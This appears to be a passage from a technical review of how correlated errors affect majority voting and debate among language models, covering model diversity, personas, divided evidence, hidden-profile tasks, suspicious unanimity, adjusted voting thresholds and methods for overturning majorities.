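The same audit shows why it is hard to pick good panels by their diversity. One measure of diversity is the share of questions that at least one of two models gets wrong. In the invented pairs above, this is 0.19 for the accurate, independent models and 0.40 for the weaker models that always err together, so the second pair counts as more diverse. Across Kim's trios, the measure was almost perfectly correlated (0.99) with average inaccuracy. After adjustment for the members' accuracy, the most consistent finding was that trios with more shared errors gained less from voting, but the relationship was modest and too weak to predict reliably which trios would beat their best member.

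Average correlation also doesn't determine how often all the models are wrong on the same question. In the earlier patterns for three voters with ρ = 1/6, the share of questions that all three missed ranged from 0 to 20 per cent. Chen points out that this share limits the accuracy of any method that must return one of the models' answers. On MATH-500, all 67 models in Chen's pool missed the same 5.2 per cent of problems, more than twice the 2.3 per cent predicted by a standard statistical model fitted to every pairwise correlation. The estimate is imprecise because it rests on only 17 problems.

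Correlated errors can also change how large a majority a panel should require before acting, as *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows.

### When a weaker model helps

A panel may have to give up some accuracy to gain different errors. Suppose two voters are copies of a model that is right with probability 0.9 on 80 per cent of yes-or-no questions and 0.4 on the rest. Both copies are right on 68 per cent of questions, both are wrong on 8 per cent, and they disagree on 24 per cent. A third voter affects the outcome only when they disagree, so majority accuracy is

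$$A=0.68+0.24\,s$$

where *s* is the third voter's accuracy on the disputed questions. The next table compares candidates for the third place. All of them err independently of the copies once the kind of question is fixed.

| Third voter | Accuracy on the two kinds of question | Competence | Correlation with each copy | Accuracy on disputed questions | Majority accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
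| Another copy | 0.90 and 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.848 |
| Weaker, with the same weak spot | 0.85 and 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.65 | 0.836 |
| Weaker, with no weak spot | 0.75 and 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.860 |
| Weaker, but strong where the copies are weak | 0.65 and 0.90 | 0.70 | −0.11 | 0.75 | 0.860 |
| Much weaker, with no weak spot | 0.60 and 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.824 |

Replacing the third copy raises accuracy if the new model is right on more than 70 per cent of the disputed questions. A model of competence 0.75 can therefore raise or lower accuracy, depending on which questions it gets wrong. The last row shows that uncorrelated errors do not make up for very low competence.

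Removing Gemini 2.5 Pro from Kohli's panel raised the panel's accuracy on MNLI by 1.3 percentage points, although four of the other judges were less accurate than Gemini. Gemini's errors closely matched those of Claude and GPT-4o. Llama 4 Scout was slightly less accurate than Gemini, but removing it lowered the panel's accuracy. Removing Scout also reduced the effective number of voters more than removing any other judge did.

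It is harder for a group of different models to beat its best member than to beat a group of copies. With three voters and two options, the majority overrules the best member only when the other two agree against it. If the best member has competence 0.9 and all three err independently, the other two must each exceed 0.75 for the vote to help. At 0.8 each, majority accuracy is 0.928. If those two have a correlation of 0.4 with each other, roughly Kohli's average, it drops to 0.877, below the best member's 0.9.

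Panels do better when their members are about equally accurate. Chen found that, when quality was matched, a group of different models with low correlation beat repeated samples from one model. Chen also cites Li and colleagues, who found that sampling the best model repeatedly often beats mixing it with others, and that mixing helps only when the models are of similar quality.

Giving better models more weight can reduce the accuracy lost by including weaker ones. With three judges of very different ability, Kuai and colleagues raised accuracy from 84.7 per cent for a plain majority to 88.1 per cent by weighting votes by past accuracy. Also reducing the weight of judges with shared errors raised accuracy only to 88.2 per cent, so almost all the gain came from weighting by past accuracy. Kohli's judges were closer in ability, and weighting them by accuracy added 0.2 points on MNLI and nothing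 on the other three tests.

### Debate between different models

ReConcile, published in 2024, was an influential early system for discussion among different models. Each model gives an answer, an explanation and a confidence score, then reads the others' responses and revises its own. A vote weighted by confidence determines the group's answer. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* reports that, of the explanations for debate's gains, the use of different models had the most consistent support in earlier research.

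The same paper tested that explanation with 80 teams of three different small models. After three rounds of debate, the teams averaged 88.4 per cent, while a vote among nine separate answers from the same three models averaged 89.4. Debate won only 83 of the 320 comparisons across teams and tasks, and a team's accuracy depended more on its members' ability than on how much they differed.

The mixed teams did do better on one measure, overturning 63.7 per cent of wrong first-round majorities, compared with 42.9 per cent for teams of copies. Part of the difference may come from unequal ability, because a wrong majority in a mixed team can consist of two weak models facing a stronger one, which can't happen in a team of copies.

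In *M3MAD-Bench*, most teams of different models scored between the worst and best teams made of copies of a single model. In one comparison, the mixed team averaged 61.9 per cent, while the worst team of copies averaged 29.3 and the best 62.6. Mixing models can therefore protect a user who does not know which model is best from relying on a poor one, much as voting does, without improving on the best one.

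Debate can also remove that protection. The best mixed debate in *SLMJury* scored 84.52 per cent, 3.29 points below its strongest member working alone, while two debates among copies lost only 0.77 and 0.69 points. In Kota's experiment, one round of discussion lowered the group's accuracy from 82.9 to 76.1 per cent. The models' individual accuracies also fell, from 81–82 per cent to 74–77 per cent. Kota attributes this to confident but mistaken models persuading correct ones. However, the experiment had no reflection control, so it is unclear how much of the loss came from asking the models to answer again.

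The best recent evidence for mixed debate comes from models trained to debate. In *Learning from Self-Debate*, a team of three Qwen3-4B and two Qwen2.5-3B agents, all with debate training, gained 5.0 points on average from debating and improved on all four benchmarks. But mixing models was not necessary for the highest final accuracy, since five Qwen3-4B agents, only three of them with debate training, reached 56.9 per cent. A mixed team with no debate training reached 52.4 per cent.

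## Personas, prompts and divided evidence as sources of diversity

Someone with access to only one good model can try to make its copies err on different questions by giving them different roles, instructions or evidence. None of these changes the model's weights, so a misconception from training remains unless a role, instruction or document happens to counteract it.

| What differs between copies | Common cause it can remove | Common causes it leaves |
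|---|---|---|
| Assigned role, such as sceptic or doctor | A shared leaning, such as accepting claims too readily | Weights and evidence |
| Prompt or reasoning method | An instruction or opening step that misleads every copy | Weights and evidence |
| Documents, tools or test results | A source that misleads every copy | Weights, including any shared way of misreading sources |

Varied wording is a poor test of whether such a change has worked, because copies cast as a lawyer and an economist may explain the same wrong answer very differently. *More Is Not More* (2026) found that personas (characters described for the model to play) clearly widened the range of opinions that models expressed, while about 60 extra words of demographic detail added almost nothing. But a wider range of opinions need not make a vote more accurate. A better test is the error correlation ρ, considered alongside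 each copy's competence.

### Assigned roles

Choi and colleagues repeated part of their comparison of debate and voting, this time giving the models personas. On GSM8K, the five copies of Qwen2.5-7B played an assistant, a mathematician, a lawyer, an economist and a programmer. For professional medicine, the personas included a doctor and a psychologist.

| | One copy | Majority vote | Best debate |
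|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no personas | 0.8713 | 0.9400 | 0.9033 |
| GSM8K, personas | 0.8047 | 0.9367 | 0.8900 |
| Professional medicine, no personas | 0.7868 | 0.7941 | 0.8162 |
| Professional medicine, personas | 0.7890 | 0.8235 | 0.8419 |

On GSM8K, the personas lowered a single copy's accuracy by almost seven points but the vote's by only 0.3 points, and voting still beat every debate. On medicine, the personas barely changed a single copy's accuracy but raised the vote's by 2.9 points. Less correlated errors would produce that result, although Choi and colleagues did not report correlations.

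On medical questions, the best of nine debates beat voting by five questions, if the test had 272 questions, as the scores suggest. The six debates in which copies read one another's answers directly all beat the vote, while the three in which one agent combined the answers all scored below it.

A second comparison favours personas. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2026) kept the pool of models fixed and changed only the personas. With eight agents on GSM8K, personas raised the accuracy of voting from 90.5 to 93.7 per cent and that of debate from 75.4 to 85.7. Voting beat debate at every group size on that benchmark. However, the pool contained three different models, so the agents were not all copies of one model. The scores also appear to be based on only 126 questions, which would make the gain for voting about four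 questions.

Errors are still highly correlated between personas where researchers have measured them. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) had three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat judge whether a text supported a claim. A sceptic looked for contradictions, an advocate accepted paraphrase and direct inference, and a domain expert checked that the text covered every part of the claim. The error correlation was 0.52 between sceptic and advocate, 0.65 between sceptic and expert, and 0.86 between advocate and expert. At the average of these correlations, the three copies are worth about 1.28 independent voters. The panel debated for two rounds, so discussion may account for some of the correlation.

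The sceptic did add some diversity on harder material. On one set of Wikipedia claims, its correlation with the advocate was only 0.29. But the advocate and the expert had a correlation of 0.93 on the same claims, and a verdict needs only two of the three votes.

Upravitelev, Solopova and colleagues (2026), in *Multiperspectivity as a Resource for Narrative Similarity Prediction*, compared two kinds of persona at judging which of two stories is more like a third. Some personas had an explicit method, such as postcolonial criticism, and others were everyday characters, such as a taxi driver. Those with a method were slightly less accurate individually (71.0 against 71.7 per cent), but their errors were less correlated (0.39 against 0.46). Their vote was right 76.0 per cent of the time, compared with 75.3 for the everyday characters, a difference of one or two items out of 200. The study also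 lacked a control in which one prompt ran 31 times, so the effect of personas can't be separated from that of repeated sampling.

The same experiment shows how variety can mislead. With 31 personas on a single model, at least one persona was right on 97 to nearly 100 per cent of items, while the majority was right on only 60 to 74 per cent. When a question has two possible answers, at least one persona must be right whenever they disagree.

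### Different prompts and methods

A role mostly changes an agent's attitude, while a prompt can also tell it how to work. Nitarach (2026), in *Model Capability Dominates*, tried such prompts on 50 olympiad-level mathematics problems, with eight attempts at each. Nitarach used the ordinary prompt and three alternatives, which instructed the model to try small cases first, to work backwards, or to classify the problem before solving it.

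Eight attempts with the ordinary prompt solved 39.3 problems on average over 21 runs, with a standard deviation of 1.7. An equal mixture of the four prompts solved 38, and two mixtures that leaned towards the ordinary prompt solved 40 each. Each mixture was run only once, and all three results lie within one standard deviation of the average, so they are weak evidence for Nitarach's conclusion that more diversity means worse performance. They better support the claim that mixing prompts brought no large gain. One likely reason is that the alternative prompts were weaker, solving 36 to 39 problems alone. Sampling at a temperature of 1 had also varied the model's reasoning before any prompts were mixed.

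Results were better for checking proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) noticed that smaller models often accept a flawed proof because they silently fill in the missing step. In one of their prompts, they therefore tell the model to repair the proof and then reject it if the repair was substantial. Their final system makes twelve calls, five with a general grading prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight result in approval.

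This raised balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on correct and incorrect proofs, by up to 9.1 percentage points over the best ordinary prompt. That figure compares twelve calls with one, so voting alone explains part of the gain. But the prompts also caught different mistakes. In an earlier search, the strictest prompt found 108 of 140 known errors, while a set of twelve prompts together found nearly all of them. An automated search had refined the set against those same errors, which inflates the total.

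In proof checking, the ordinary prompt allowed every copy to make the same identifiable slip, which a different instruction could prevent. Nobody had identified such a slip in the olympiad experiment.

Rewriting the panel's prompts also fixed few errors in Ji's study. Of 120 test items, 49 stayed wrong under the original prompts and all seven automatically generated rewrites. The best rewrite corrected seven items, all ones on which the panel had previously declined to give a verdict. No other version solved anything that the best one missed, so a vote among the versions could not have beaten it. Varying the prompt helped slightly more on the legal documents in *Same Scores, Different Decisions*. Voting over three different prompts raised accuracy by 0.19 to 1.11 points, but results on a further 93 targets did not establish a benefit from voting.

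### Dividing the evidence

Unlike roles and prompts, different evidence can give one copy a fact that the others have no way of learning. Suppose three reports bear on a yes-or-no question. One points to the correct answer 90 per cent of the time, each of the other two does so 60 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. Each copy knows how reliable its reports are and reads them perfectly.

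| What the three copies read | Average copy before discussion | Vote before discussion | Vote after sharing all reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same weak report | 0.600 | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| All three reports | 0.900 | 0.900 | 0.900 |
| One report each | 0.700 | 0.792 | 0.900 |

Only the copies with divided evidence gain from discussion. Before discussion, the two copies with weak reports can outvote the one with the strong report. Afterwards, every copy can weigh all three reports properly. The strong report favours its answer by nine to one, while two weak reports that agree favour theirs by only 2.25 to one (1.5 × 1.5), so the strong report always determines the answer.

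The first two rows match Dietrich and Spiekermann's model, in which discussion changes nothing when everyone has the same sources. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) proves the same for any exchange of messages, provided the reader is ideal. Real models may still gain from the extra computation in a debate, as they can from repeated sampling.

What the copies tell one another also matters. If the three in the example exchange only their answers, none of them can tell which answer rests on the strong report. Sharing probabilities would be enough here because the reports err independently, but it is not always enough. In *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?*, Chu and Shen (2026) describe a task in which one agent knows which of two connectors a customer ordered and another knows which one arrived. If both types are equally likely, each agent correctly puts the chance of a match at 50 per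 cent, and neither learns anything from the other's figure. If they name the connectors, they can tell whether the two match. In a fuller version of the task, combining probabilities gave 44 correct answers out of 60, while sharing the facts gave 60.

### Hidden profiles in people and models

Psychologists have studied divided evidence since Stasser and Titus introduced the hidden-profile task in 1985. In such a task, the facts that everyone knows favour a wrong option, and the right one emerges only if members pool what each knows alone. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives an example with three jurors. All three know the same two incriminating facts, and each also knows one exonerating fact that the others do not. If every fact counts equally, each juror votes guilty, even though together they know three exonerating facts and only two incriminating ones.

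Ordinary conversation tends to leave such a profile hidden. If each juror mentions each known fact with probability 0.3, an incriminating fact comes up 66 per cent of the time, because any of three people can raise it. All three exonerating facts come up in less than 3 per cent of discussions. Experiments confirm this tendency. *Consilience* (2026) reports that a 2012 meta-analysis by Lu, Yuan and McLeod found that groups discussed much more shared information than unique information. *Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* reports that the meta-analysis covered 65 studies, and that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than groups in which every member had all the information.

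Language models have the same difficulty. Li, Naito and Shirado (2025), in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs*, built 65 hidden-profile tasks and tested groups of copies of 15 models. After discussion, the groups were right 30.1 per cent of the time on average, compared with 80.7 per cent for single agents with all the facts. The best model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, reached 67.1 per cent. On three of the tasks, discussion raised the accuracy of human groups from 12.5 to 38.5 per cent and that of GPT-4.1 from 0.8 to 23.3 per cent.

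The main obstacle was disclosure, as tests on 18 of the tasks made clear.

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini-2.5-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Discussion with a running summary | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and an objection to the leading option, then all decide | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Each agent discloses everything at the start | 92.6% | 98.2% |

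Once the facts were shared, both models used them well. Telling agents to share facts worked less well than forcing them to. In a separate test on three tasks, an instruction to share all information raised GPT-4.1's accuracy to only 46.7 per cent. Assigning a role can also bring out hidden facts, but unreliably. Telling one agent in four to dissent raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3 to 49.2 per cent but lowered Gemini-2.5-Flash's from 88.9 to 30.6 per cent.

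Five copies of a weaker model, Llama-3.1-8B, did worse than guessing in an experiment by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi. They chose among four candidates, using shared criteria that favoured a decoy and private criteria that favoured the right candidate. They were right 7.7 per cent of the time when they voted without discussion and 18.2 per cent when they debated. Guessing would be right 25 per cent of the time, and a single copy that saw all the criteria was right 92.5 per cent of the time. When the copies received messages about unrelated questions instead of their peers' messages, accuracy was 24.8 per cent. The copies rarely disclosed all their private criteria, and when a copy and its four peers all named the decoy, that copy abandoned it only 4.4 per cent of the time, so the debate mostly reinforced the shared mistake.

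### The cost of dividing evidence

Each copy is less competent before discussion when it sees only part of the evidence. In the example with three reports, the average copy's competence drops from 0.9 to 0.7, and even perfect discussion only brings the group to where it would have been if every copy had seen all three reports. The loss was far larger in Li and colleagues' tasks, where accuracy before discussion was between 8 and 22 per cent. But they kept a generated task only if GPT-4.1 did badly on it with divided evidence and well with all of it, so their results describe the worst kind of division rather than a typical one.

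Dividing evidence among ideal readers can never beat giving each of them all of it. The reason to divide it deliberately is that real readers are imperfect. Suppose three documents each point to the right answer 80 per cent of the time, independently, and a model that reads all three follows the most vivid one. Copies of the model that read everything will agree with one another and be right 80 per cent of the time. If three copies each read a different document and then vote, the majority will be right 89.6 per cent of the time. Division is unavoidable when the material is too long for one prompt or when only some agents may see it.

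*Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* tested deliberately dividing evidence among models, using 375 prediction-market questions. Three copies of GPT-5.4-mini each read the most relevant half of the documents and a separate share of the rest.

| Evidence and discussion | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Half shared, forecasts and reasons exchanged | 77.9% |
| All shared, forecasts and reasons exchanged | 75.7% |
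| Half shared, no discussion | 74.1% |
| Half shared, forecasts exchanged without reasons | 70.4% |

Dividing the evidence without discussion did worse than letting everyone read and discuss all of it, and exchanging only forecasts did worse still. Dividing the evidence and allowing a full exchange did 2.2 points better than having everyone read and discuss everything, a difference of about eight questions. That lead is not secure, because three runs of the better arrangement averaged 76.7 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.2 points, and the half-and-half split was the best of three that the researchers tried on the same questions.

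The paper also derives how far division should reduce error correlation. If *s* is the share of evidence that is public, and an agent's error is *s* times a public part plus 1 − *s* times a private part, then

$$\rho=\frac{s^2\sigma_{\text{pub}}^2}{s^2\sigma_{\text{pub}}^2+(1-s)^2\sigma_{\text{priv}}^2}$$

where σ² denotes the variance of each part, and ρ here is the correlation between errors in the forecast probabilities. With equal variances, sharing half the evidence gives a correlation of 0.5 and sharing 30 per cent gives about 0.16. Yet accuracy with 30 per cent shared was only 75.5 per cent, which the paper attributes to agents having too little in common to interpret one another's reasons. The formula also assumes that errors from private documents are unrelated, which fails if copies misread the same kind of document in the same way.

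## What agreement shows when votes are correlated

When several copies of a model give the same answer, an observer becomes more confident in it. How much more confident the observer should be depends on how often the copies would agree on a wrong answer.

Suppose voters are independent, each has competence *p*, and both answers to a yes-or-no question are equally likely beforehand. Each vote for an answer multiplies the odds in its favour by *p*/(1 − *p*), and each vote against it divides them by the same number, so the odds depend only on the margin. At competence 0.8 the factor is 4. A 3–2 vote then gives odds of 4 to 1, or a probability of 0.8, and a 5–0 vote gives odds of 1,024 to 1, or a probability above 0.999.

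### When one question in ten traps everyone

Now suppose that one question in ten leads every voter to the same wrong answer. On the other nine, each voter is right with probability 0.8 and they err independently, so overall competence is 0.72. The probability that a unanimous vote of *n* voters is right is then

$$\frac{0.9\times0.8^n}{0.9\,(0.8^n+0.2^n)+0.1}$$

| Voters | Share of questions with a unanimous vote | Unanimous vote right | Unanimous vote right if nothing trapped them | Majority accuracy (coin toss for ties) |
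|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.568 | 0.81 | 0.985 | 0.806 |
| 5 | 0.395 | 0.75 | 0.999 | 0.848 |
| 10 | 0.197 | 0.49 | almost 1 | 0.882 |

Ten voters rarely all get an ordinary question right, but they always vote unanimously on a trapped one, so about half of their unanimous votes come from traps. The majority still becomes more accurate as the panel grows, because most ordinary questions produce a split vote and the majority is usually right on those.

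In this example, any dissent proves that the question is not a trap. With five voters, a 4–1 majority is right with probability 0.985 and a 3–2 majority with probability 0.8, both higher than the unanimous vote's 0.75.

A trap that catches every voter is an extreme case. If each voter instead has a one-in-ten chance of avoiding the trap, the majority on a panel of ten is most likely to be right when the vote is 7–3.

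| Vote among ten | 6–4 | 7–3 | 8–2 | 9–1 | 10–0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority right | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.73 |

Unanimity is suspicious here only because voters agree more reliably on trapped questions than on ordinary ones. Suppose they were right 99 per cent of the time on ordinary questions and, as before, all wrong on trapped ones. One voter would be right with probability 0.891, and five who agreed would be right with probability 0.895. Agreement among copies that nearly always give the same answer therefore adds almost nothing to a single answer, though it is not a warning sign.

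### Suspicious unanimity in line-ups and courts

Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, analysed the general version of this problem, in which a rare hidden failure affects every observation. In one example, a police line-up, they use earlier experiments to set the chance that a witness picks out a guilty suspect at 52 per cent, and estimate the chance for an innocent one at about 13 per cent. They then suppose that one line-up in a hundred is so biased that 90 per cent of witnesses choose the suspect, guilty or not.

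If half of all suspects are guilty, the probability of guilt peaks at about 0.94 after three unanimous identifications and falls with each additional one. Even if only one line-up in ten thousand is biased, ten unanimous identifications are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish court, which acquitted a defendant in a capital case if all 23 judges voted to convict. With their figures for the judges' error rates and one biased trial in a hundred, the probability of guilt is about 0.59 after a 23–0 vote but above 0.999 after a 17–6 vote. This statistical justification is a modern reconstruction, and Gunn and colleagues warn that real judges would have talked to one another. The Talmud's stated reason for the rule is instead that a court should wait a day before passing sentence, in case new points emerge for the defence.

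Gunn and colleagues' example from computing is closer to repeated sampling from one model. A standard test for prime numbers wrongly accepts a composite number at most a quarter of the time, so 64 independent repetitions should reduce the risk to 2⁻¹²⁸. But a stray cosmic ray can flip a bit in the program and make it accept every number, and more repetitions on the same machine cannot reduce that risk. They put the chance of this at about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ over a month on an ordinary computer, roughly 2⁸⁰ times the risk the repetitions were meant to achieve.

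Confidence can recover if witnesses at a biased line-up still identify the guilty slightly more often than the innocent. It falls while bias becomes the more likely explanation, then rises back towards certainty as the weaker evidence from each identification accumulates. Confidence does not recover in this way on a question where a model's most likely answer is wrong.

Applying this to language models requires an estimate of how often they are unanimously wrong. One in ten is plausible, since Batra and colleagues found that debating copies of Qwen were unanimously wrong on 9.8 per cent of questions.

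### How people read correlated reports

People often treat correlated reports as if they were independent. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, asked participants to estimate a hidden number from several reports. In one task the hidden number was −23, and computers drew four noisy signals of it: 810, −822, −99 and 409. Their average, 74.5, was the best estimate for someone who ignored any prior expectation.

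One group of participants saw the four signals. The other saw the first signal, 810, and then its average with each of the other three: −6, 355.5 and 609.5. This second group could recover the other signals by doubling each average and subtracting 810. The mean of the four numbers they saw is 442.25, which gives the first signal 62.5 per cent of the weight instead of 25 per cent. The median estimate was 75 in the first group and 208.5 in the second.

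Enke and Zimmermann measured neglect on a scale from 0, fully correcting for the overlap, to 1, ignoring it. In the main experiment, with 47 people in each group, the median was 0.68 for correlated reports and 0.05 for independent ones. Tripling the stakes barely reduced neglect (0.65), and estimates did not improve over the ten tasks. When Enke and Zimmermann sorted participants into two types, about 17 per cent corrected almost completely, while the rest averaged 0.79.

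In a simpler version of the task, the median fell to 0, so most people can allow for a shared source when the overlap is easy to see. The overlap is rarely that easy to see in a panel of models, because the answers do not come with a list of the training data or misconceptions behind them.

Averaging estimates that share a source gives that source too much weight, but agreement can also be evidence against the answer agreed on. Fehrler, Hochleitner and Janas (2020), in *Too Good to be True*, designed an experiment to show this. Participants guess whether an urn is red or blue after seeing three draws from it. Each urn contains three balls of its own colour and two of the other, but if the urn is red, there is an even chance that all three draws will be blue regardless of its contents.

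Three blue draws then occur with probability 0.6³ = 0.216 if the urn is blue and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.4³ = 0.532 if it is red. A participant who sees three blue balls should therefore choose red, which will be right 71 per cent of the time. A participant who treats the draws as independent will choose blue and be right only 29 per cent of the time. After two blue balls and one red, blue is the better choice and will be right 75 per cent of the time.

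*Too Good to Be True* (2026) reports that participants performed poorly overall. Members of three-person groups could share their draws before voting, but the groups were only about as accurate as individuals. According to Sasahara and colleagues, people often treated the correlated signals as independent. Sharing all three draws therefore did little to help the groups.

### How often a panel should disagree

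If correlated voters agree too often, a shortage of disagreement might reveal the correlation. Sasahara and colleagues calculate how much disagreement to expect without it. They count a vote as split when each side has at least two votes, since even a good panel will often have one member who errs. For *n* independent voters of competence *p*, with *q* = 1 − *p*, the probability of a split is

$$P_{\text{split}}=1-p^{\,n-1}(nq+p)-q^{\,n-1}(np+q)$$

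The two subtracted terms are the probabilities that at most one voter is wrong and that at most one is right. With 20 voters of competence 0.9, the majority is right more than 99.999 per cent of the time, yet the vote is split, with at least two voters on each side, on about 61 per cent of questions. Frequent disagreement is therefore not evidence that voting has failed.

Sasahara and colleagues also compare how quickly splits and correct majorities become near-certain as a panel grows. The probability of a wrong majority shrinks roughly like (4*pq*)^(*n*/2), and the probability of near-unanimity roughly like *pⁿ*. The two rates are equal when *p* = 4*q*, which means *p* is 0.8. When *p* is lower, splits eventually become more common than correct majorities. At *p* = 0.7, this first happens with 14 voters. The difference matters when presenting results to users, who may take a split as bad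 news, but it doesn't affect accuracy, because a vote can be both split and correct.

The expected split rate is more useful as a benchmark. In the example with the trap, five independent voters of competence 0.72 would split on 41 per cent of questions, but the trapped voters split on only 23 per cent. Sasahara and colleagues call such a shortfall a dissent deficit. In their simulations of 14 voters with competence 0.7, the split rate fell from 95 per cent under independence to 63 per cent when the voters' underlying scores were correlated at 0.5. The rate of unanimous wrong answers rose from one question in twenty million to about one in 66.

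Unequal competence can produce the same shortfall even when votes are independent. Four independent voters of competence 0.8 split two against two on 15.4 per cent of questions. If three have competence 0.95 and the fourth 0.35, the average is still 0.8, but they split evenly on only 9.0 per cent, because the weak voter usually dissents alone. Measuring each voter's competence separately removes this problem.

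Question difficulty also affects the split rate. Sasahara and colleagues take 14 voters with competence 0.51 on half the questions and 0.89 on the rest, who err independently on each question. These voters split on 73 per cent of questions, compared with a benchmark of 95 per cent for their average competence of 0.7. The paper recommends adjusting for difficulty before inferring dependence.

That adjustment suits a researcher who wants to know whether voters influence one another or share weaknesses beyond the difficulty of the questions, but not an observer deciding whether to trust a unanimous vote. A trap is a difficult question on which voters err independently in the technical sense, so a full adjustment for difficulty would remove the deficit the trap causes, even though the voters could still agree on a wrong answer.

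A normal split rate does not prove independence either. Suppose four voters are all right on half the questions, evenly divided on 40 per cent and all wrong on 10 per cent. Their competence is 0.7 and their error correlation is about 0.37, but they split evenly more often than independent voters would (40 per cent against 26). Calculating the split rate expected under independence also requires an estimate of competence, which usually comes from labelled questions (those with known answers). Even a split rate clearly below the expected one describes only the panel as a whole, and cannot identify which of its unanimous answers are wrong.

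### Adjusting the size of the required majority

One way to allow for dependence is to change how many votes a panel needs before it acts. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* considers panels that approve or reject items, such as computer programs. Requiring unanimous approval protects well against independent errors. If three models each wrongly approve a quarter of bad programs, all three approve only 1.6 per cent of them. If they always wrongly approve the same bad programs, all three approve 25 per cent, and requiring unanimity only rejects more good programs.

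The method estimates how often each model approves good items and bad ones, and how strongly each pair of models' votes are correlated on good items and on bad ones. It then predicts the harm from mistakes at every possible threshold, given how harmful it is to approve a bad item relative to rejecting a good one. The paper tested the method with 28 models and 174,384 votes on fact verification, mathematical solutions, code review and truthfulness. It used half the items for estimation and the other half for testing.

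| How the panel sets its threshold | Average loss (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Simple majority | 60.25 |
| Cheapest threshold, assuming independence | 52.50 |
| Cheapest threshold, allowing for correlation | 50.77 |

The best method reduced the loss by 15.7 per cent, but more than four fifths of that reduction came from accounting for costs and individual error rates. Accounting for correlation contributed the rest, although it changed the chosen threshold in about 41 per cent of cases. Every estimate depends on labelled items, which came from the same four benchmarks as the test items, so a new task would need new labels.

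A threshold also can't express the Sanhedrin's rule, because if four approvals out of five are enough, so are five. Yet the same paper shows that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence of quality when the models' votes are more correlated on bad items than on good ones. Gunn and colleagues recommend an upper limit as well as a lower one where such failures are possible. For a model panel, exceeding the upper limit could trigger a further check instead of a rejection.

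### Overturning some majorities

Another approach keeps majority rule but looks for votes where the minority is probably right. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 answer 1,754 questions separately and then debate for two rounds. The final vote was two to one on 686 questions, and the dissenter was right on 175 of those, or about a quarter.

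Always siding with the dissenter would therefore greatly reduce accuracy. He and colleagues instead trained a small statistical classifier on 22 features of each debate, including how often agents changed position, whether the dissenter introduced new arguments, and how GPT-4o rated each side's reasoning. The classifier overturned 48 majorities, 39 correctly and 9 wrongly, which raised accuracy by 1.71 percentage points. When GPT-4o read the debates and chose the answer itself, it made 70 correct changes and 94 wrong ones, and accuracy fell by 1.37 points.

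The gain of 1.71 points is probably an overestimate, because He et al. chose a separate cut-off for each of six benchmarks using the same predictions on which they then scored the method. The best single cut-off for all six gave a gain of 1.08 points, but it was also chosen using the results. The classifier needs labelled examples of split votes, which are scarce, and one benchmark supplied only 33.

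### Auditing the reasoning

A judge that reads entire debates may be swayed by the number of agents on each side. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge*, give the judge less to read. Their software breaks each agent's solution into steps and merges steps with the same meaning to form a tree that branches where the solutions diverge. At each branching point, an auditing model sees the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then chooses the better-supported branch.

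Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on pairs of branches, one leading to the known correct answer and one to a wrong answer. The majority was right in some training cases and wrong in others, so the auditor could not succeed by always siding with the majority or always siding against it. Across four multi-agent systems and four benchmarks, auditing was on average about 3.2 percentage points more accurate than majority voting. With Qwen2.5-7B on GSM8K, where voting already scored 92 to 94 per cent, the gain was only 0.4 to 0.7 points.

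On GSM8K, the auditor recovered 65 per cent of the cases where only a minority was right and kept 97.3 per cent of correct majorities. An ordinary model judge recovered 6.7 per cent and kept 89.6 per cent. If the vote is right on 83.5 per cent of questions, losing 2.7 per cent of those lowers accuracy by 2.3 points, so the auditor improves overall accuracy only if a correct minority exists on more than about 3.5 per cent of questions.

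The auditor needs known answers for training but not for each new question. Its accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of problem therefore depends on whether its skill at comparing steps carries over to them. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the auditor has little to compare when every agent follows the same mistaken reasoning.

Overturning majorities has the same limit. In the experiment by He and colleagues, a perfect rule for choosing between the two sides of a split would have raised accuracy from 74.3 to 84.3 per cent, but still left almost one question in six wrong. Catching a unanimous error requires a check from outside the panel, such as running the code or consulting a source that none of the agents used.

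### Votes before and after debate

Debate can erase the evidence that these methods need. Suppose the five voters in the trap example discuss each question and all adopt the initial majority's answer. Every final vote is then 5–0 and is right with probability 0.848. Someone who had recorded the first votes could distinguish initial 4–1 votes, where the majority is right with probability 0.985, from initial 5–0 votes, where it is right with probability 0.75.

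The benchmark for independent disagreement also applies only to first votes. After debate, voters may show less dissent than the benchmark predicts because they shared a misconception, because a good argument persuaded them, or because they deferred to one another. If the first votes already show too little dissent, persuasion and deference cannot explain it, provided that nobody saw another answer before voting.

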